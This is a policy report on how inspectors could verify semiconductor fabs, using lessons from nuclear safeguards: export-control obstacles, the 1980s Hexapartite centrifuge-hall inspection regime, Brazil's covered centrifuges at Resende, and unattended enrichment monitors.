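US export law treats some conversations and tours as exports. If a foreign national in the United States learns controlled technology, this counts as a deemed export to that person's country. If it happens in another country to someone from a third country, it is a deemed reexport. Slides from a webinar by the chip-design industry group ESD Alliance (2026) list phone calls, training sessions and facility tours with visual inspection among the ways this can happen. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals.

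The table shows how the rule would apply if inspectors learned controlled American technology during a visit.

| Inspector's nationality | Fab in Arizona | Fab in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| American | Not a deemed export | Not a deemed reexport |
| Taiwanese | Deemed export to Taiwan | Not a deemed reexport |
| French | Deemed export to France | Deemed reexport to France |
| Chinese | Deemed export to China | Deemed reexport to China |

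Whether a deemed export requires a licence depends on the technology and the inspector's country, and a Chinese inspector would need one far more often than a French inspector. Under the regulations, seeing a machine counts as a deemed export only if it reveals controlled technology, meaning information needed to develop, make or use the item. Counting scanners from the aisle probably reveals none, but looking inside an etching tool or reading its manual might.

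If an inspectorate had 100 inspectors and 20 fabs to visit, and each inspector needed a separate licence for each fab, there would be 2,000 applications, or about 7% of the roughly 30,500 that BIS processed in 2025. That number would be manageable, but the average wait of 62 days would rule out short-notice visits unless the inspectors got their licences beforehand. The US government could also refuse a licence to any inspector it distrusted, which would give it a veto over who inspected fabs in other countries.

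Inspectors' reports could also be subject to export controls. If a report described controlled technology, emailing it from Arizona to a headquarters in Europe would count as an export under US law. South Korea and Taiwan have their own laws restricting the transfer of important chip technology, so one report might need permission from several governments.

A treaty could solve most of this by requiring its members to exempt inspectors from export rules. US export rules already have exceptions for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, and for the organization that inspects chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both employ people from many countries. An exemption would remove only the legal obstacle, and operators would still want to limit what inspectors see.

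The end-use checks in China are the main case of a rival state's officials entering factories. They are easier to accept than a treaty inspection would be, because the officers usually come to see American products that the US government and the toolmaker already know a good deal about. The officers would learn much more from a Chinese company's own tools, or from the recipes it runs on American ones.

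The checks also depend on the threat of losing American tools, which a Chinese fab faces if it shuts out American officers. China has much less to withhold from an American or Taiwanese fab that shuts out Chinese inspectors. A treaty could make up for this if the main toolmakers' home countries agreed to cut off parts and service to any fab, including their own, that refused an inspection.

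## Design studies that opened centrifuge halls to inspectors

By the 1970s, many governments had promised to admit inspectors to their uranium enrichment plants. Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they were not diverting uranium to bombs. But governments and inspectors then argued for more than a decade, mainly over whether inspectors could enter sensitive areas such as the cascade halls. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) recounts the dispute from American, British and German documents.

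### What a cascade hall could hide

Inspectors worried about highly enriched uranium, a bomb material that contains at least 20% uranium-235. Most of the work of making it goes into the early stages of enrichment. *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) puts the work of reaching 5% uranium-235 at nearly four-fifths of that needed to reach 90%.

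The IAEA aims to find out within a month whether a plant has made highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. At 90% enrichment, that is about a litre and a half of metal. Inspectors who stayed outside the hall could weigh the steel cylinders of uranium gas entering and leaving the plant. But an operator might bring in extra uranium, rearrange the pipes, and take out a small amount of product without inspectors weighing any of it.

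Operators still wanted the inspectors to stay outside, because an engineer from a country without centrifuges might take home ideas for building them.

The two sides could compromise because the evidence and the secrets are mostly in different places. Signs of cheating would show up in the pipes between the machines, in unexpected equipment, and in the enrichment of the gas, while the most valuable secrets are inside the machines. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) tells designers that inspectors do not need to verify the internal details of the rotors, the bearings, or the scoops that draw off the gas. But an expert walking through the hall could still learn something from a pressure reading on a display.

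### Six countries and two inspectorates

In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to settle the matter. They were the United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, also took part.

Three of the six, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, ran a joint enrichment company, URENCO, with a plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. Walker found that they spent the project's first year trying to agree on a common position, sometimes with no success at all. By late 1981, the British and the Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors for Almelo. Such a deal would presumably have exposed British and German secrets too, since the partners shared their technology.

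Walker grants that the partnership slowed the talks, but thinks it produced a better result than the Dutch would have reached alone. The partnership made it harder for any one country to misuse the technology, and the limited access that the talks produced was worth the wait. The comparison is hard to test, because nobody knows what terms the Dutch would have accepted on their own.

*Gamma techniques for IAEA* [International Atomic Energy Agency] *safeguards* dates the project's main conclusion to February 4, 1983, and *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) dates the project's end to that March. The project chose limited-frequency unannounced access (LFUA), which lets inspectors into the cascade halls at short notice a limited number of times a year. The project's own report, which Menzel published in *Safeguards Approach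 for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, calls LFUA the best way to get credible inspections while protecting sensitive information and limiting the burden on operators.

The participants also wanted the approach to apply equally to every country that had the technology. No operator would then have to reveal more than its competitors did.

### 290 ways to inspect one plant

Before the project settled on LFUA, American engineers studied the alternatives for a plant the United States was planning at Portsmouth, Ohio. *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981) describes eight process buildings. Each would hold 48 cascades, with overhead cranes to move the centrifuges and a utility bay at either end for pumps, electrical equipment and chemical traps.

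The engineers considered two questions that inspectors might ask: whether highly enriched uranium could be present, and whether the declared amounts of ordinary uranium were correct and complete. They listed five places for a radiation detector: the cascade floor, the utility bays, the crane bays above the machines, the roof, and openings in the wall. They had five types of fixed detector and seven portable ones. Inspectors and plant staff could share the work in three ways for fixed detectors and two for portable ones. The total follows:

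fixed: 5 types × 3 ways × 2 questions × 5 places = 150

portable: 7 types × 2 ways × 2 questions × 5 places = 140

The engineers dropped 171 of the 290 combinations as irrelevant, such as a detector for cascade pipes on the roof, where there are no cascade pipes. They dropped another 26 as impracticable and 9 as ineffective, which left 84.

The engineers then grouped combinations that needed similar access, which reduced the 84 to 14. They merged the utility bays with the cascade floor because inspectors could learn little from the bays alone, and the plant would have needed a long, high wall to block their view of the centrifuges from there. Merging similar strategies reduced the 14 to eight, and the engineers added two that combined fixed and portable detectors.

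| Strategy | Who would use or install the instruments | Estimated entries into the building |
|---|---|---|
| Portable detectors on the cascade floor | Inspectors | Weekly to monthly |
| Portable detectors used from a crane | Inspectors | Weekly to monthly |
| Fixed and portable detectors on the cascade floor | Inspectors | Quarterly |
| Fixed and portable detectors in the crane bays | Inspectors | Quarterly |
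| Fixed detectors on the cascade floor | Inspectors | Quarterly to yearly |
| Fixed detectors in the crane bays | Inspectors | Quarterly to yearly |
| Detectors on the roof | Inspectors | Little or none |
| Detectors in wall openings | Inspectors | Little or none |
| Sealed detectors on the cascade floor | Plant staff | Little or none |
| Sealed detectors in the crane bays | Plant staff | Little or none |

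The first strategy gave inspectors the best chance of detecting cheating, but also carried the highest risk of revealing information they weren't supposed to learn. Adding fixed detectors cut the visits from weekly or monthly to quarterly, because the instruments would keep measuring between visits. Even the strategies in the last four rows might require inspectors to enter occasionally to confirm that the underlying assumptions still held.

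The study was less exact than the sequence 290, 84, 14 and 10 suggests. A small group of employees of Union Carbide, which ran the government's Oak Ridge enrichment plant, made the judgements after talking to experts at three national laboratories. Some of these judgements had very little experimental evidence behind them. The group counted a method as practicable if its effect on costs seemed reasonable, but gave no figures and left the effectiveness of the strategies for later work.

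### Wall openings, cranes and sealed boxes

The engineers proposed cutting openings, called wall ports, in the end walls above the roofs of the utility bays so that inspectors could observe the cascades without walking among them. Inspectors could stand on the roof, install a camera or a detector in the opening, and service it from outside. Each building would need 8 to 48 openings, or 64 to 384 for the whole plant, and the existing design had none. The detectors would also be far from most of the machines, and the engineers doubted that enough radiation would reach some of the detectors.

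The crane bays were closer. Fixed detectors could hang from the cranes or the building's support columns, and one or two cameras per bay could watch for tampering. A laser on the wall could measure the crane's position.

Inspectors could also ride on a crane. An escort would take them up a covered stairway. Staff would then move the crane wherever the inspectors asked and position a detector on a centrifuge below. The operator would have to build extra ladders and catwalks, and could not use the crane to move machines during the inspection.

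In the strategies that relied on plant staff, the inspector would hand over a sealed detector and wait outside while an employee took the measurements. The detector would record the results or transmit them in encrypted form, and its casing would show if anyone had opened it. Because no outsider would enter the hall, the operator would not have to cover anything and would need almost no notice.

It was hard to prove where an employee had taken the detector. An employee asked to measure one pipe could hold the detector against another. The engineers found no workable way to rule this out for detectors that measure a single pipe or centrifuge. They kept only directional detectors, which measure radiation from a wider area, and required electronic locators to confirm the detectors' position. They still considered portable detectors handled by staff the most technically difficult option, and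 warned that it might not be feasible.

The proposed limits on cameras were stricter. One idea was for an employee to carry a video camera through the hall while the inspector chose the order of the shots. A clock in the recorder would show how long the employee took to move between places. Another was to put the camera on a cart that would read coded markers along its route and measure distance by counting wheel turns.

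Gordon and colleagues rejected both because the operator would control the camera, the recorder and everything else. An employee could film the wrong machines, and the inspector would have no independent way to tell. They accepted a fixed camera because inspectors would know where it was and what it could see. The objection is weaker if a fab technician holds the camera while the inspector stands a few metres away, because the inspector can watch where the technician points it.

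Six of the ten strategies depended on features that only Portsmouth had, such as its cranes and the layout of its roofs, so they were of limited use to a project that wanted one approach for all its members' plants. The United States cancelled the Portsmouth plant in 1985, before it reached full production.

### An unannounced entry, from notice to departure

The inspectors choose a date the operator cannot predict. They may already be at the plant for a scheduled inspection, or they may come only for this visit. They notify the national authorities, and the operator must let them into the cascade hall within two hours.

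Two hours is enough time for an operator to close doors, cover displays and find an escort. The operator probably could not restore rearranged pipes in that time, but could disconnect a cylinder and wheel it away. Boyer and colleagues therefore suggest putting cameras at the stations where cylinders connect to the plant. Inspectors could switch the cameras on when they announce a visit.

Durst and colleagues report that some governments do not allow unannounced inspections at night, at weekends or on holidays. If inspectors can come only during a 40-hour working week, the operator knows there will be no inspectors in the hall for about three-quarters of the week.

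The Hexapartite participants expected inspectors to enter the halls 4 to 12 times a year at plants with a capacity of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, the industry's measure of enrichment. Durst and colleagues later gave a range of 4 to 14. Both ranges fall roughly between the quarterly and monthly visits in the Portsmouth study. Inspectors also come 12 to 15 times a year to check the uranium outside the halls, though they can combine these visits with entries to the halls.

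Government representatives may accompany the inspectors, as long as they do not delay or obstruct them. The operator and the inspectors agree on the route beforehand. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) advises designers to plan routes that give a clear view of the necessary pipes and keep the secret equipment out of sight. It accepts curtains or covers only where restricting access would not protect the secret well enough. Brazil tested this principle when it hid its centrifuges at Resende.

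Inside, the inspectors look for equipment that could feed uranium into the cascades or withdraw it, bypassing the declared stations. They also check whether anyone has connected cascades in series. Normally, the cascades work side by side, each enriching natural uranium to the level that reactors need. If an operator fed the product of one cascade into another to enrich it further, a few such steps could produce material for a bomb.

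The inspectors look for changes by comparing the pipes with reference photographs from earlier visits. They can hold a radiation detector against the header pipes, which carry gas to and from whole cascades, to check for highly enriched uranium. In some plants, fixed enrichment monitors have done this continuously.

The inspectors may also wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, which can find tiny traces of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA has used this method in cascade halls since 1996. Its rules also provide for gas samples, but Durst and colleagues found that operators seldom allowed these to be taken inside the halls, so inspectors relied on wipes and gas samples taken elsewhere.

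None of this requires the operator to stop the centrifuges. The annual stocktaking of uranium is much larger, and can take ten inspectors five working days at a large plant. The plant usually keeps running through that too, because halting a centrifuge plant in stable operation would be uneconomic, according to the IAEA guide. Inspectors watch staff replace the cylinders connected to the plant with ones the inspectors have already checked, and then measure the removed cylinders.

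### Terms for each plant

The general approach leaves many details open, and the parties settle them in a document called a facility attachment. The IAEA bases its draft on the attachments of similar plants, then negotiates the text with the national authorities and the operator. The attachment can specify which instruments the inspectors will use and how often, what samples they will take, and where they may put cameras.

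The best time to negotiate is before construction, because if the IAEA asks for a change once the plant is built, the operator may have to move pipes or find room for equipment in a crowded hall. Durst and colleagues recommend colour-coding the pipes and running them overhead in plain view, or under the floor beneath removable hatches. They also advise against basements or other hidden spaces next to the cascade hall, since inspectors would want to know what was in them.

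Operators and governments usually refuse to allow surveillance cameras in centrifuge halls. They object less to temporary cameras outside, which inspectors commonly use during the annual stocktaking to watch cylinders move to and from the plant.

The reference photographs present a similar problem, because they show the hall in detail and inspectors need them at every visit. The solution is to keep them at the plant in a locked enclosure with both an IAEA seal and a government seal. Sensitive drawings are stored the same way. The IAEA seal would show if the operator had opened the enclosure to alter a photograph to match a new arrangement of pipes, and the government seal would show if inspectors had opened it on their own.

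Joint sealing has become more important as inspectors' instruments have improved. At newer plants, inspectors have used a laser scanner that builds a three-dimensional image of the hall. The image makes changes in the pipework easier to find, but it also contains far more design detail than an inspector could remember from walking through.

### Managed access

LFUA gives inspectors a right of entry, whereas managed access lets operators and governments restrict what inspectors see. Managed access comes from the Additional Protocol, which many countries signed after Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light in the early 1990s. The protocol gives inspectors a much broader right, known as complementary access, to visit places they do not routinely inspect. Under managed access, the host can restrict such a visit in order to "prevent the dissemination of commercial and proliferation-sensitive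 information", as Durst and colleagues put it.

| | LFUA | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is the plant making highly enriched uranium? | Is there undeclared nuclear material or activity? |
| Where | Cascade halls | Anywhere on a nuclear site, and some workshops and laboratories elsewhere |
| Notice | Two hours | Two hours if inspectors are already at the site for another purpose, otherwise 24 |
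| How the operator protects secrets | Terms agreed in the facility attachment | Managed access |

Under the protocol, governments must declare the factories that make centrifuge rotors or assemble the machines, and inspectors can request complementary access to them. An operator may guard these factories even more closely than the cascade hall, because a rotor in a workshop has no casing to hide it.

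Durst and colleagues advise the host to state in its declaration to the IAEA, before inspectors arrive, which places need managed access and why. The host must still let inspectors conclude with reasonable confidence that there is no undeclared activity. If it will not let them wipe a particular surface, for example, it must make every reasonable effort to offer another way to answer the same question.

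If the host hides too much, the inspectors may leave without an answer, and the matter may go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents its member countries. Typically, the two sides then clarify the terms and the inspectors come back. The host has to escort them twice, and evidence could disappear between visits.

### The price of each limit

The next table lists what each side gives up. Most entries are inferences from how the arrangements work, because the design studies did not measure these losses.

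| Arrangement | Cost to inspectors | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| A few entries a year | Cheating between visits may leave no visible sign | Staff must be ready to receive visitors at two hours' notice |
| Agreed route | They cannot check equipment that is out of view | Planning the layout, and labelling pipes |
| Covers and curtains | They must trust or test what is behind them | Fitting them, and answering questions about them |
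| No cameras in the hall | No record of changes that staff later reverse | More visits than cameras might require |
| Joint-seal storage | Analysts at headquarters cannot study the pictures | A secure enclosure, and an official to open it |
| Managed access | Answers may be less certain or come later | Preparing the site, and possibly a second visit |

The cost of limiting the number of entries is the easiest to estimate. Boyer and colleagues use this formula for visits at random times:

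chance of detection = 1 − (1 − days of cheating ÷ days available)^number of visits

The table applies it to a cascade hall over a full year. It assumes that inspectors always notice cheating if they enter while it is happening and never notice it if they enter afterwards.

| Entries a year | If the cheating lasts 30 days | If it lasts 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 11% |
| 12 | 64% | 28% |
| 52 | 99% | 76% |

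If inspectors could enter only 12 times a year instead of weekly, an operator who cheated for a month would have about a 36% chance of escaping detection, up from about 1%. The real chance of escape is probably lower, because wipe samples can reveal highly enriched uranium long after the operator has removed it, and restoring the pipes to match the photographs takes time. Even a 64% risk of getting caught may be enough to deter a government that has a lot to lose. But four visits a year seem too few without some other monitoring in between.

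The checks outside the halls have also become weaker as plants have grown. No scale or laboratory is perfectly accurate, so the measured amounts of uranium entering and leaving a plant never match exactly, even if the operator is honest. For a plant with a capacity of 6,000 tonnes a year, Boyer and colleagues estimated in 2010 that the typical error in the annual balance is 152 kilograms of uranium-235. That is about twice the amount the IAEA wants to be able to detect, which is 75 kilograms in low-enriched uranium. At 1,000 tonnes, the error is only 26 kilograms. The Hexapartite participants had the smaller size in mind when they suggested how often inspectors should visit.

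The 1983 approach also had no specific measure against an operator feeding undeclared uranium into the plant and enriching it to the normal 5%. The declared accounts would stay in order, the pipes would look the same, and a detector would find nothing unusual in them. The operator could then finish the enrichment in a small secret plant, which would have only about a fifth of the work left to do. The IAEA did not take up the problem seriously until 2005.

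The 2006 paper by Boyer and colleagues proposes a "mailbox", a tamper-resistant computer in which the operator would record details of every cylinder each day, including when staff connected it to the plant and disconnected it. Inspectors would arrive at random times and compare the entries with the cylinders they found. An operator secretly using a fifth of a 1,000-tonne plant would need about 19 days to produce low-enriched uranium containing 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors would need 13 random visits a year for an even chance of catching that operator.

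The mailbox would also help inspectors check the declared uranium, but only if the cylinders were still there when the inspectors arrived. The operator would therefore have to hold each cylinder for a set time before using or shipping it. The table lists four schedules that Boyer and colleagues designed to give about an even chance of detecting a diversion. The last column is based on the 2010 paper's assumption that a plant of this size fills 118 product cylinders a year.

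| Random visits a year | Length of each visit | Holding time | Product cylinders waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 days | 32 days | 10 |
| 10 | 3 days | 20 days | 6 |
| 14 | 3 days | 14 days | 5 |
| 18 | 2 days | 11 days | 4 |

The operator could thus choose between receiving more visits and holding more idle stock. Under the existing system of 12 inspections a year, the operator held cylinders for about 30 days. Boyer and colleagues favour 10 to 14 random visits, which would cut the holding time by a third to a half. Inspectors could make their unannounced entries into the cascade hall on the same trips.

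## Operating experience with hidden centrifuges and unattended instruments

A mailbox gives inspectors the operator's declarations, but they still have to enter the cascade hall to check that nobody has rearranged the pipes. In 2004, Brazil refused to let them do this freely at its new enrichment plant in Resende because they would see its centrifuges.

### The panels at Resende

The Brazilian navy had designed the centrifuges, and a state company was installing them to make fuel for power stations. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection* (2004) reports that inspectors arrived in April and could not see many of the centrifuge parts. Brazil let them stay near the plant and watch uranium arrive and leave.

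Brazil objected to the short notice for unannounced entries, reportedly because it feared that two hours would be too short to cover the sensitive parts (Squassoni and Fite, *Brazil as Litmus Test*). Permanent covers would solve that problem. In September, Brazil proposed to keep panels about two metres high around the centrifuges and lower them slightly to show the tubes that carry gas in and out, an unnamed official said in NotiEn's *Brazil Stands Firm on Inspections, IAEA Backs Down* (2004). When three inspectors came on October 19, they saw pipes and valves, but the panels hid the rest.

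The inspectors returned on November 16, and nine days later the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2004) reported that he was confident the agreement would allow credible inspections and still protect Brazil's commercial secrets.

According to Squassoni and Fite, Brazil and the IAEA apparently agreed that Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first module, a block of four cascades, but had to redesign the casings for later modules. As part of this arrangement, the IAEA added seals and surveillance at the points where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades.

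The new casings were probably a better long-term solution than the two-metre panels, which hid everything behind them. A casing that hides the bearings still lets inspectors walk around the machine and look at every pipe. Most chip tools already have a casing, so a fab might need to cover only screens, labels and a few windows.

### Commercial secrets or a borrowed design?

Brazil said its centrifuges had two magnetic bearings instead of one, which reduced friction. NotiEn reports that Brazil claimed the technology was 30% more efficient and 25% more cost-effective than that of American enrichment plants. The United States was then using gaseous diffusion, an older process that consumes far more electricity, so the comparison doesn't show that other centrifuge makers had anything to copy. Outsiders could not check the claim because the design was secret.

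The IAEA said it had to see the centrifuges to be sure that nobody was diverting uranium, and it asked for similar access at other plants. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), an article in *Science*, warned that if Brazil were granted an exception, Iran could demand the same treatment, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave no legal ground for treating the two countries differently.

The article argued that Brazil could connect a hidden supply of uranium behind the screen. Inspectors would see less product than the plant made and conclude that the machines were inefficient. It also argued that a considerable amount of uranium could go unaccounted for at a plant the size of Resende.

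The second argument looks weak. The article's highest projection for Resende was 200 tonnes of separative work a year. If measurement errors shrink in proportion to a plant's size, the estimates by Boyer and colleagues imply an error of about 5 kilograms of uranium-235, far below the 75 kilograms the IAEA wants to be able to detect. But even accurate accounts of declared uranium can't reveal a hidden supply. To rule one out, inspectors would have to follow every pipe up to the panels, and the surveillance would have to cover every place where somebody could connect a cylinder.

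The article suggested that Brazil really wanted to hide where its design came from. In 1996, Brazil arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for URENCO. Germany wanted to prosecute him for selling blueprints to Iraq. According to NotiEn, the Brazilian navy admitted that Schaab had worked on secret military projects. Squassoni and Fite also mention rumours of a Pakistani design.

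Brazil's science minister insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian. Schaab's work in Brazil gave the country an opportunity to obtain a URENCO design, but it does not show that the machines at Resende used one. A fab could face the same suspicion. A chipmaker that had copied a rival's recipe would have an extra reason to hide it, and inspectors looking at a covered screen could not tell whether the chipmaker was protecting its own secrets or stolen ones.

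### Inspections in Brazil since 2004

IAEA inspectors usually work in Brazil alongside inspectors from ABACC, a joint agency of Brazil and Argentina. ABACC's secretary, Marzo (2025), counted more than 3,500 ABACC inspections in the two countries, over 350 of them unannounced. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) says the year's joint inspections, including unannounced ones, were successful. The two countries' nuclear sites had 80 surveillance cameras, and ABACC owned 47 of them.

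In December 2025, ABACC and its partners trained six ABACC and six IAEA inspectors in the procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants, with the practical part held at Resende. Inspectors are evidently still going there more than 20 years after the dispute. But the published inspection totals cover every type of nuclear site in Brazil and Argentina, so they don't show how often inspectors enter the halls at Resende, or whether the covers have ever kept them from resolving a question.

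### A monitor that answers yes or no

Unattended instruments protect secrets by giving inspectors a measurement without showing them the machines. Some also act as an information barrier, a device or procedure that gives inspectors an agreed result but withholds the data behind it.

The Continuous Enrichment Monitor (CEMO), developed in Britain for the IAEA, is an example. Baker, Dekker and colleagues (1994), in *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants*, explain how it works from the operator's side. A detector sits on the pipe that carries enriched gas out of a cascade and counts the gamma rays from uranium-235. The count rises if the gas is more enriched, but also if there is simply more gas in the pipe. To tell the difference, the monitor sends X-rays from a small cadmium source through the pipe and measures how many the gas absorbs, which gives the pressure.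 Then:

enrichment = constant × uranium-235 signal ÷ gas pressure

The enrichment is unchanged if the signal and the pressure both double, but if the signal rises fivefold at the same pressure, gas that was 4% uranium-235 is now 20%, which counts as highly enriched uranium.

Operators treated the pressure as confidential, so the monitor gave inspectors only a yes-or-no answer. *New generation enrichment monitoring technology for gas centrifuge enrichment plants* (2008), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, says the monitor could distinguish uranium of about 4% from uranium above 20%. The wide gap helps prevent false alarms, because a reading for ordinary product would have to be about five times too high to cause one.

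The detectors were also outside the cascade hall, with their electronics in a sealed cabinet up to 100 metres away. Inspectors could check the seals and repair the equipment without seeing a centrifuge. URENCO had to provide only a short length of suitable pipe, space for the cabinet and a reliable power supply.

URENCO ran eight detectors at Capenhurst, in north-west England, from July 1992. They confirmed that the cascades were making low-enriched uranium and registered when the gas stopped flowing. After a new cascade started up, one detector needed recalibrating because uranium had built up on the inside of the pipe and gave a signal more than twice as strong as the gas did.

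URENCO also tried the monitor for a few days at Almelo on a pipe that combined the output of several cascades. This setup would need fewer monitors, but an operator could remove gas before it reached the detector, so inspectors would have to watch the pipes between the cascades and the detector.

By 2009, monitors were in use on 22 cascades in Britain, but they had become less popular. That year URENCO invited 77 people from plants, inspectorates, governments and laboratories to a conference. Friend reports in *URENCO Conference on GCEP Safeguards, held in December 2009* that many of them thought the monitor was too expensive and its old software was hard for inspectors to use. The cadmium source also loses half its strength every 1.27 years, so somebody had to replace it periodically and recalibrate the instrument.

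The portable detector that inspectors carried into the halls needed liquid nitrogen for cooling, and many delegates found it cumbersome for the little information it gave. The one in Britain became unreliable, and its users withdrew it in 2008.

### The price of a false alarm

Baker and colleagues warned that a false alarm would take a lot of work to resolve and cast unwarranted doubt on the plant. The expected number is:

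false alarms per year = monitors × readings per year × chance that a reading is wrong

If 22 monitors each take a reading every hour, they take about 193,000 readings a year. If one reading in 10,000 wrongly shows highly enriched uranium, there will be about 19 false alarms a year. An error rate of one in 10 million would produce one false alarm about every 50 years. A fab with sensors on hundreds of tools would need a similarly low error rate.

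An information barrier makes a false alarm harder to dismiss, because inspectors can't check the underlying data for signs of a fault. The operator may then have to choose between revealing the data and admitting inspectors to the hall. It would help to agree beforehand which data the operator will release after an alarm.

A genuine alarm may also be useless if the evidence is gone before inspectors arrive. *The Problem with Continuity of Knowledge in Enrichment Plant Process Monitoring* argues that an instrument that detects suspicious material should include some way to contain or track that material until inspectors can respond. For a fab, this might mean holding a box of wafers in a sealed store.

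### Continuous data

Newer monitors record the enrichment itself. The On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) combines gamma-ray counts with pressure and temperature readings, so it does not need a radioactive source (Younkin, March-Leuba and Garner, *A Robust and Flexible Design for GCEP Unattended Online Enrichment Monitoring*). The IAEA had begun to use it by 2016, according to *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016).

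Another continuous monitor, from Los Alamos, did well in a trial at Capenhurst. *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP* (2012) reports that its error was normally below 1% of the reading, which for uranium enriched to 4% means between 3.96% and 4.04%. The measured enrichment sometimes jumped by about 2% of its value, perhaps because of clock errors. The data were quick and cheap to collect but expensive and very slow to analyse.

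Inspectors can use such figures both to check the uranium accounts and to look for highly enriched uranium. But OLEM measures the combined gas from a group of cascades. Younkin and colleagues acknowledge that it would not directly detect an operator who isolated one cascade in the group to make bomb material.

An operator could also claim to have shut down a whole group of centrifuges for maintenance, then rearrange the pipes while the monitors showed nothing. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, point out that checking every such shutdown in person would be a heavy burden, and suggest remotely monitored seals on important pipe connections. Inspectors at a fab would have the same problem when a power sensor shows that a scanner is off. They would have to visit at least some of the machines that the operator says are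 down.

Some people at the URENCO conference feared that detailed monitoring would reveal how the centrifuges worked. Many also opposed sending data to IAEA headquarters, where people unknown to the plant's government might see it. The table compares these objections with those to the simpler monitor.

| | Yes-or-no monitor | Continuous data |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors receive | Whether the plant is making highly enriched uranium | Enrichment over time |
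| What else they can check | Very little | The uranium accounts |
| Operators' main objections | Cost, upkeep and false alarms | The same, plus leaks of process data and threats to computer security |

### Readings every ten minutes

Operators can also limit how often inspectors receive data. At Georges Besse II, a large French plant, scales continuously weigh the cylinders connected to the cascades. *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021) reports that inspectors receive a weight only every ten minutes, because more frequent readings might reveal commercial or technical secrets. A one-way data link prevents malware on the inspectors' system from reaching the plant's controls.

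The IAEA adopted this approach in November 2020 and cut the working days its inspectors spent on inspections by 60%. Euratom's inspectors put in as much effort as before, partly to maintain the computer system. The operator no longer has to hold cylinders for monthly inspections or disconnect them for the annual stocktaking. But the system had been in development since 2008, and protecting it against cyberattacks took considerable work and money. Inspectors still make unannounced entries, partly to confirm that the data are genuine.

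The uranium accounts may not require weight readings even as often as every ten minutes. Garner and Whitaker, in *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Weight Data*, simulated a plant with a capacity of 4,000 tonnes of separative work a year. If readings are too far apart, inspectors miss the true weight of a cylinder just before it is filled or just after it is emptied, and uranium appears to be missing.

| Time between readings | Error in the annual uranium-235 balance |
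|---|---|
| 24 hours | 3,563 kg |
| 8 hours | 283 kg |
| 4 hours | 83 kg |
| 3 hours | 37 kg |
| 2 hours | 8 kg |
| 1 hour | None |

Garner and Whitaker recommend three hours or less between readings, which keeps the error below 75 kilograms. The French plant provides 18 times as many readings as a three-hour interval requires, but the extra ones may help inspectors recognize falsified data. The simulation also assumed that the hoses attached to a cylinder added nothing to its weight. When the hoses added 7 kilograms, the errors grew sharply even with frequent readings. An extra reading each time someone opened the weighing station would reduce these errors.

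A fab could limit its data in a similar way. A counter that gave inspectors the number of wafers per day, instead of the time of each wafer, would hide how fast a scanner printed any particular layer. The inspectors would still need a way to confirm that the counter worked and that no wafers had bypassed it.

### A retired plant for training and tests

Arms Control Wonk's *Non-Technological Safeguards* (2009) quotes Friend, then URENCO's head of safeguards and security, as writing that a competent inspector on site was more effective than complex remote monitoring. Friend complained that many developers cared more about the technology than about whether it would be practical at a plant.

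Trials at working plants can solve that problem, but they use the operator's time and may disturb production. Veldhof (2014), in *Overview of Conducted Field Trials at URENCO*, says URENCO would support a trial only if it saw a likely benefit and the trial did not interfere unnecessarily with production or security.

A closed plant avoids much of this difficulty. In August 2024, the IAEA, URENCO, its three partner governments and the United States launched a training and test centre at Capenhurst. World Nuclear News' *IAEA Centre of Excellence launched at Capenhurst* reports that the centre reuses a decommissioned centrifuge plant and is the only facility of its kind. Inspectors can train and engineers can test new instruments there without putting production at risk. URENCO's *Centre of excellence for non-proliferation and safeguards announced* (2024) said the centre would be fully operational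 in 2025, but public announcements do not make clear whether it met that date.

A retired fab could serve the same purpose for chip inspectors. They could practise gowning, finding serial numbers and fitting sensors on old tools, where a mistake would not ruin any wafers. Old tools would be less useful for testing a sensor meant for the latest EUV scanners.

### Have inspections interrupted enrichment?

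The best public evidence comes from URENCO. By 1994, inspectors had been entering its cascade halls for about nine years and also visited monthly to check the uranium. Baker and colleagues reported that the cascades were available around 99% of the time, which leaves about 88 hours of downtime a year. They said most stops lasted minutes, and gave power cuts and support system failures as example causes. They did not mention inspections, although an operator would have had good reason to complain if inspectors had stopped its machines.

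This is one company's account, and its list of causes may not be complete. It is also weak evidence about fabs, because URENCO designed its centrifuges to run for more than ten years without maintenance, and inspectors could get most of what they needed from pipes outside the machines.

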